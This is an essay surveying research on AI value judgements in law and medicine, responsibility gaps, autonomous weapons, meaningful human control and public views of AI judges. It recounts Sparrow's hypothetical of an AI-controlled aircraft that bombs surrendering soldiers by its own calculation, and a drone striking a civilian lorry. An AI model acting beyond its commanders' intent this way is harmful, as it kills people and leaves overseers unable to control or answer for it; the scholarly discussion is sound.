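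Further training on a small number of human decisions partly corrected the models. Their choices moved closer to people's, and they became more willing to express indecision, though still not in the way people do. This method can teach a model what a population prefers, but not whether that preference is fair. Most people in the study would give a heavy drinker lower priority than a light one, and a doctor who believes alcoholism is an illness may think they are wrong.

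### What counts as reasonable

Legal questions often depend directly on ordinary people's values. A shop is negligent if it takes unreasonably long to clean up a spill, and no statute sets the number of minutes. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, points out that judges who answer such questions are accused of relying on the intuitions of an elite, and that only wealthy litigants can afford surveys. Arbel suggests that courts could use language models to check what ordinary people think.

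Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how well models make value judgements by putting 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. The questions included how many loud events a football ground near a quiet neighbourhood should hold in a year, how many weeks the police should be able to track a suspect's car without a warrant, and how many days the government should be able to detain an immigrant before removal. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the others gave the ideal amount.

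The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, which is impressive for questions that can't be settled by looking up a rule. But they varied less than people's answers, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed number. The models' answers also tended to favour the government and companies more than people's did, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

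Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research. They gave no background in their questions and told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning. The human respondents also had little information, and took less than seven minutes on average to complete the whole survey. A jury that heard evidence about a particular shop and spill might answer differently, and so might a model given the same evidence.

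If the bias towards governments and companies is real, it would matter most to the people Arbel hopes to help. A customer who slips on a wet floor and cannot pay for a survey would get a free estimate of public opinion, but the estimate would slightly favour the shop. The court could correct for this bias if somebody had measured it for that model and that kind of question.

### Moral advice without a moral adviser

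Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged moral advice from language models to be more balanced or more empathetic than human advice, though people remained reluctant to give machines moral authority. They also cite research showing that people can recognise AI-written moral reasoning by its language and may discount it when they think a machine produced it. Ratings of balance and empathy measure how advice comes across, and advice that comes across well can still be bad.

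The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that nobody should follow a machine's moral advice, however good it sounds. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller sets out his argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. Sparrow distinguishes advice about facts from advice about what one ought to do. A borrower can sensibly take a financial adviser's word for which loan is cheaper. But someone deciding whether to have a child should follow another person's moral advice only if that person has moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. Such a person has something to say and can "stand behind their words". Sparrow argues that we recognise these qualities through facial expression, body language and tone of voice, which machines lack, so we can never recognise machines as moral authorities.

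Møller rejects each step. Readers judge an author's wisdom from a book without seeing the author's face, and a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can still give good moral advice. People also accept a friend's word that a stranger is wise. And a person can have good judgement without having authority. Møller imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter who has lived by Christian values for years and judges Christian moral questions superbly. Few people know how good his judgement is, but those who do have reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that it is reasonable to follow any person or machine that judges better than we do.

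These examples refute the claim about faces and voices, the weakest part of the argument, but do less to undermine the idea of standing behind one's words. The veteran and Henry have lived with the consequences of their moral choices, which is a large part of why their advice carries weight. Møller names relevant moral experience as a mark of a good moral judge. A language model has learned from many written accounts of other people's experience, but it has never had to keep a promise to its own disadvantage.

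How much this matters depends on how the listener uses the advice. If a model's advice reminds a judge that a defendant is the only carer for his mother, she can see for herself that this is relevant, and it doesn't matter where the reminder came from. If the advice is only that release would be wrong, she needs a reason to trust the model. A long record of good advice could be that reason if good judgement is what counts, so this part of Sparrow's argument weakens as models improve. Better advice doesn't weaken the part about commitment, because there is still nobody who is committed to the answer.

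### Judgement as statistical output

A more sweeping objection is that language models do not judge at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model's answer as a walk through a network of words. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and selects one. They argue that nothing in this process aims at truth. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and claim that a model has only a substitute for each, such as predicting text in place of weighing values.

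They add that larger models do not change this. More data and computing power make the answers more fluent and humanlike, but the underlying computation stays the same.

This means that better performance cannot refute the argument. But if the description fits both an old model that does no better than a coin toss on the Kansas case and a new one that never makes a mistake, a court cannot use it to decide which to trust. Similarly, describing a judge's brain as cells exchanging electrical signals would not show that she cannot weigh values. The objection counts against a model's decisions only if it predicts something about them.

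A system that only continues familiar patterns should do worst on cases unlike any it has learned from, and value judgements are often hardest in those cases. Researchers could test this by inventing dilemmas with no close precedent and checking whether a model's answers remain sensible when small but morally important details change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make some predictions of this kind, for example that a model may read a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They acknowledge that newer models recognise emotional tone better, but consider the improvement fragile.

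The objection also concerns the effect on users. A search engine gives people several documents to evaluate, while a language model gives them one finished answer, so they can feel that they know something without having judged it for themselves. This concern grows as models improve, because readers have less reason to question a fluent answer that is usually right.

Posner also questions whether the plausible legal argument a model writes is what produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment suggests the same problem in judges, whose opinions discussed precedent while their votes followed the defendant's character. Researchers exposed this in both cases by changing one fact and checking whether the decision changed, which is a better test of a model or a judge than reading the explanation.

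### One set of values for many cases

A single model that decides many cases removes the noise that Kahneman and colleagues criticise, but it also removes disagreement about values. In the bail example, a judge should detain a defendant with a 60% chance of committing a crime if she thinks a needless detention is less than 1.5 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If half of a city's judges put this ratio at 1 and half at 3, half of the defendants with this risk will go to jail. If the city replaces the judges with one model, a ratio of 1.4 will send all of these defendants to jail and a ratio of 1.6 will send none, so a small difference in the model's values can change the outcome for every defendant near the threshold.

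The defendants at least receive equal treatment, and it is hard to defend a system in which liberty depends on which judge is on duty. But disagreement between judges also has uses. When two courts decide the same question differently, lawyers notice, a higher court hears the arguments, and the law may improve. If every court used the same model, no conflicting decisions would draw attention to a mistaken value judgement. Katz and Zamir, who found far less variation among models than among people, also think consistency is generally a virtue but has shortcomings.

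Courts would still have to choose a model, and that choice can decide the outcome. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract. Suppose a supplier has promised its stock to one customer and receives a much better offer from another. It could break its promise, compensate the first customer in full and still make more money. Some people see nothing wrong with this because nobody ends up worse off, while others think a promise should be kept even when breaking it is more profitable. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases.

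A court that bought either system would be taking a position in a long-running moral dispute, perhaps without knowing it. It could instead consult several models and have a person decide the cases where they disagree. That would have worked well here, but it would fail where the models lean the same way. Patel and colleagues cite research in which different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, possibly because the models learn from much of the same text.

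A court also cannot assume that a model will answer consistently. Posner and Saran cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which three older models were asked which side should win a legal dispute. The models often gave different answers to identical questions, and the least stable did so on up to half of them. This variation has none of the benefits of human disagreement, because it does not reflect a difference of principle.

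Some cases are so close that either result would be defensible. For these, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A litigant might object that the flip is equally arbitrary whoever makes it, but Posner's point seems to be that people can criticise a judge's choice and the judge or her successors can respond, whereas people soon come to accept a model's choice as a given.

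### How far courts have gone

Judges already use AI, mainly for legal research. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported, followed by reviewing documents. About a fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond, and only six appeal judges replied.

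Legal research can still affect values, since it determines which arguments a judge considers. A few judges have gone further and asked a model what a disputed term means. One federal appeal judge asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in his opinion, though the answer did not decide the case. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) consider judges' present choice of AI tools unsatisfactory and recommend that the courts run their own secure system for testing the most capable models. This would also let judges find out what values a model's answers reflect before they rely on it.

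AI may first replace human judgement in private disputes, where the parties can agree to it. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven arbitration platform, and such systems could decide disputes much faster and more cheaply.

In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's judicial department said it would introduce an AI platform for judicial decisions over 18 months, under full human supervision and review, as Erin (2026) reported in *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*. The department expects the platform to make decisions faster and more consistent. If the platform drafts rulings for judges to approve, judges in every courtroom in the emirate could see how it weighs values before they form their own view of a case.

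## Whether a person must answer for the decision

Even a machine that weighed values as well as a good judge and made no more mistakes would sometimes jail a man who should have gone free. When a judge makes that mistake, the man knows who decided and can ask her to defend the decision or admit that she was wrong. If a machine decided, there may be nobody he can ask. Much of the debate about this problem concerns weapons, because their mistakes kill people, but it began with more ordinary machines.

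### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating instructions, which describe what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

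A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense either, because the lift learns by trial and error and so must make some errors, even if its designers can prove that its average performance will eventually be as good as possible.

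Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, which may work too fast or have better information than their operators. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of using a machine. A system that diagnoses lung cancer is most useful where there is no experienced pathologist, and a hospital with a pathologist to check every result would not need it. Matthias thinks society will not give up these machines, so it must either blame people for things they could not control or accept a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

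Societies already accept some harms for which they hold no one responsible. For example, a signal from Earth can take 20 minutes to reach a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars. If a technician loses the vehicle in a sandstorm during such a delay, nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the cost.

The cancer example suggests that the gap is narrower than Matthias describes. The programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. They may be unable to answer for a particular false alarm, but they can answer for that trade-off, which was a value judgement about how bad each error is. Similarly, for most risk scores in American courts, the formula does not change itself while a court is using it and somebody chose the threshold, so an official can explain and defend both. The gap is widest for systems that nobody can inspect and that keep changing after people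 start relying on them.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five kinds of responsibility gap. The table applies them to a man who spends two months in jail because of a machine's mistake.

| Gap | Who may be missing | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain publicly what happened | A duty on the court to investigate and report |
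| Compensation | Someone to pay him | An insurance fund |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent such mistakes | A law that assigns the duty to a named official |
| Virtue | Someone who is disposed to take responsibility | Training and professional standards |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nothing, unless somebody was at fault |

Laws and money can do a lot about the first four. They cannot make a person guilty who did nothing wrong.

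### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks the lack of anyone to hold responsible is a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

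The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by launching the weapon, much as an officer does by firing artillery that may land off target. But unlike artillery, the weapon chooses its own targets. The more its reasoning, rather than the officer's orders, determines whom it attacks, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

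Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that made us sympathize, so that we would owe it something if it later proved innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition. If one did, sending it into battle would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that an army that denies its enemies even this treats them like vermin. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

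Requiring a person to approve each attack would ensure, for a time, that someone could be held responsible for it. Sparrow expects armies to remove that person eventually, because combat may become too fast for human decisions and because an enemy can disrupt the link between the weapon and its overseer. Once one country has autonomous weapons, its rivals will have a strong reason to acquire them too. Even when a person is still in charge, there can be no one who can fairly be held responsible. For example, a fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft because AI has marked it as hostile on his display and he has no time to check.

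Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too young to be fully responsible for what they do. The comparison partly works against him, because when a child soldier kills civilians, we blame the commander who armed the child, even if he never ordered the killings. An officer who launches a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict is reckless in a similar way, and a court could punish her for that.

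Blame is harder to assign when an officer has good reason to trust a thoroughly tested weapon and it then bombs people who are surrendering. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a way of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible. However, if the weapon nearly always attacks the kind of target the officer intended, she can answer for most of the deaths it causes.

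### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general, agrees beforehand to answer for whatever automated weapons do.

This is fairer than blaming an unwilling officer, and it gives the relatives somebody to confront. But agreeing to take punishment does not make the general guilty, and a court might jail her when she had done nothing wrong. The agreement makes more sense if she also has the power to ground the weapons. She would then have a strong reason to investigate early signs of trouble, and ignoring them would be her own fault.

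Institutions can take on responsibility as well. Danaher discusses an argument by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci about a hospital whose managers must divide a budget between different treatments. The managers would be responsible for a bad result if they divided the budget themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why that should change if they hand the task to a machine. He seems right about the decision to delegate. The Australian government chose to use income averaging in Robodebt, so it could not reasonably have blamed the calculation for that choice.

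Danaher also reports a more sceptical reply from Daniel Tigard, who argues that if no machine or person is a suitable target for blame, the demand for a culprit is mistaken and there is no gap to fill. He may be right about blame, but a man who spent two months in jail by mistake may mainly want an explanation and an apology, which he can reasonably want even if nobody deserves punishment.

### When a gap may be welcome

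Danaher himself argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which a person can meet one obligation only by failing another. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail someone she had a duty to help, whichever she chooses.

Some philosophers deny this, arguing that she cannot have a duty to do the impossible. Danaher answers with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who learns that his wedding took place on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday. But a man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble the second case, because the obligation a person does not meet does not disappear.

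People can cope with a tragic choice by denying that it is tragic, taking responsibility for it or handing it to someone else. Denial depends on ignoring the truth, and taking responsibility can bring guilt and undeserved blame. Handing the choice to another person moves the distress to that person. A machine feels no distress, at least at present, so delegating the choice to it could spare everyone that distress. Danaher points out that this works only if the public does not hold whoever delegated the choice responsible.

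Danaher would allow people to delegate only tragic choices, and only to reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose their moral skill. One objection is that a lottery would work just as well. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry two, they can draw lots. Danaher agrees about the raft, but replies that a health service dividing money between hospitals has many unequal considerations to weigh, and a lottery would ignore them all.

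A more serious objection is that officials could describe any awkward decision as tragic and use a machine to escape blame for it. Danaher wants an open discussion before each decision is delegated, and suggests that a public insurance fund could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

The machine would not remove the tragic choice altogether. Somebody would still have to decide how it should weigh a kidney patient's age against the number of people who depend on her, or at least accept the weights it had learned. A committee could do this once, with time to think, which would be a relief to the tired doctor who would otherwise have to decide at night. Danaher is less persuasive when he suggests that a system may sometimes be better for hiding how it balances values, because a patient's claim to know why she went without a kidney outweighs other people's comfort.

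Most court mistakes are not tragic in this sense. If a machine confuses a defendant with another man who has a long criminal record, jailing the defendant fulfils no competing obligation, so nobody can use Danaher's argument as an excuse.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners who want people to remain responsible for the use of force usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase they seldom define. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) derives two necessary conditions for such control by adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

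One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be able to do so in circumstances that have not yet arisen. For example, it would detect children near a target if there were any, and would not report any if there were none. The image classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition even if all its answers so far have been right, because it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

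The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a road and destroy rocket launchers. Its designers trained it on pictures of lorries carrying long tubes. In its first month it destroys nine launchers and nothing else, but it would also have fired at a lorry loaded with drainpipes if one had come past. The drone fails the tracking condition despite its perfect record, because it responds to long tubes and not to the commander's reason for attacking, which is to stop the rockets.

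The programmers know about this weakness but assume officers will decide where the drone is safe to use. The commander knows she will have to answer for its attacks, but nobody has trained her to understand its limits, and she trusts it too much. The programmers and the commander each meet only half of the tracing condition. If the drone kills a plumber, there is a responsibility gap, even though they all meant well and broke no rules.

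The army could fix this without asking a person to approve every attack. It could train the commander until she understood the weakness, and use the drone only on roads closed to civilian traffic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can control a weapon from a distance and through decisions they made earlier. They do not think someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has control, even though that person is in the loop.

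The training would have to be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, under the definition, an officer who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has meaningful control over the weapon. Control ensures that somebody can answer for what happens, but it does not make the conduct right.

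On this account, a machine could decide every bail case without a judge and still be under meaningful human control, provided that it responded to the reasons the law recognises and that an official understood it and accepted responsibility for its decisions. This would resolve the worry about responsibility without requiring a person to decide each case, but Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers such tasks would remain.

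### Where governments stand

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are already using autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. Many governments want a treaty to regulate them. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October. A group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028.

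The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty when the member states met in Geneva in November. The member states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

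The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Lex International, a philanthropic group, also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

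The United States and China have made broader statements about human control. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* but found no such agreement in the written statements. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

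A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. If a soldier approves a target two seconds after a machine proposes it, he is involved in the decision, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, his involvement alone would not show that he or anyone else had control.

### Doctors who own their decisions

In medicine, the case for keeping a person responsible for decisions no longer depends on that person knowing more than AI. The doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman made this case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) explains that they accept AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing patients from written cases and health records. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, a choice with no single correct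 answer.

Clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses or difficult social circumstances, and a patient's goals may differ from what the trial measured. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the standard treatment, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation". They call accountability the doctor's "enduring role", but say it is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result.

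They partly mean that people decide better when they have something at stake. A doctor who will have to answer for the outcome weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve their relationship if things go badly.

This is plausible, but having a stake in a decision can also distort judgement. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient. Fear of blame may also explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study became stricter after a violent crime, though misconduct did not fall.

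The other part of the argument is about answerability, which is worth having even if a doctor's involvement doesn't make the decision more accurate. A patient who takes a serious risk on someone's advice may want that person to stand by the advice, explain it if it turns out badly and go on looking after her. A machine could give the same advice without being able to make that commitment. Tasioulas wants the same answerability from judges. It may not be worth much extra risk, though. If a doctor's involvement made serious harm noticeably more likely, many patients would surely choose the machine and look for commitment elsewhere.

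### The moral crumple zone

Making a doctor responsible for a result is also unfair if she has little power over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and protect the organisations that built it or chose to use it. Danaher gives Elish's example of automated driving, where blame may fall on users who usually had no say in how the system was designed or run.

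Suppose a hospital has a doctor approve 120 treatment recommendations a day from an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases. If she catches half of the errors, she will still sign about six wrong recommendations in a five-day week. The hospital chose the software and the number of cases, and the manufacturer knows far more about the software's weaknesses than she does. But her signature is on the record, so a harmed patient will probably complain about her first.

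Parsons and Rodman could fairly reply that this doctor does not own her decisions in their sense, since she has no time to reason about them. But a hospital can still use their language to tell its doctors that they remain accountable, without giving them the time or authority that real oversight needs.

A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility according to what each party could have changed. The doctor would answer for ignoring a warning she had time to read, the hospital for the workload, and the manufacturer for a fault it had concealed. This might make it harder for an injured patient to get compensation, because each party could blame the others. The hospital could solve this by compensating the patient first and then recovering the money from whoever was at fault.

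### A judge who cannot be sued

A human decider can also have too little responsibility, rather than too much as in the crumple zone. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a lawsuit in which a litigant accused a state judge of relying wholly on AI to decide his case. Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even wrongful or malicious ones. The litigant argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act.

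The court disagreed. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge, as Volokh reported for Reason. Nobody has shown that she relied on AI, and the court did not need to determine whether she had, because she would have been immune either way.

Volokh points out that under the ruling, litigants can still appeal in the state courts, and a judge may face disciplinary proceedings there. Immunity is meant to let judges make unpopular decisions without fear of lawsuits. Still, a litigant who insists on a human judge so that someone will answer for the decision may get less than he expects. The litigant in this case had a named judge, but he could not make her pay for the harm, and his lawsuit could not establish whether she had thought about his case at all.

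An appeal would help a person only if he could find out that the judge had used AI. Courts could require judges to record how they used AI in each ruling, which would make it easier to raise the matter on appeal. A court that openly let a machine decide, and made a named official explain and correct the machine's errors, might offer more accountability than a judge who used AI in secret.

### Whether people think machine decisions are fair

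The people affected may care about some of this more or less than philosophers do. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They also varied whether the litigant had a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret.

On average, participants thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI judge. Hearings and interpretable decisions narrowed the difference, and in some circumstances people rated an AI court at least as fair as a human one. Participants seemed to favor human judges mainly because they believed human judges would be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI judge would let litigants speak, or understand their point of view, mattered less.

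Later work suggests that people's trust in algorithmic judges depends on the kind of case. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 people and an analysis that pooled data from 3,039. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in algorithms was especially low in emotionally complex cases, and higher in cases that were simple or only technically difficult.

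If people object to AI judges mainly because they expect more mistakes, their objection may fade as machines improve and the public learns of it. Their reluctance to have AI judge emotional cases could last longer. However, both sets of experiments asked about imagined cases, and someone actually facing prison may care about different things.

Perceptions of fairness matter in practice because people are more likely to obey a court they think is fair, but they don't show whether the court is fair. Suppose a court adds a hearing to its automated procedure but never passes what the defendant says to the machine. People who didn't know the machine never received the defendant's words would probably rate the procedure as fairer than before, though the defendant would be no better off. A charming judge can likewise seem fair while treating one group more harshly than another.

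The same reasoning applies if the public comes to prefer machines. Most people might be happy for an AI to sentence offenders because it was quick and usually right. The few people it wronged would still have nobody to answer their complaints, and the majority's satisfaction would not count as an answer.

Surveys could still help if they asked more specific questions. Researchers could tell participants that a court has jailed an innocent man. They could vary whether a human or a machine made the decision, and whether a named official investigates, explains the mistake and apologises. If the official's response mattered more to participants than whether a human or a machine decided, that would suggest that people want someone to answer for the decision, and that this person need not be the one who makes it.
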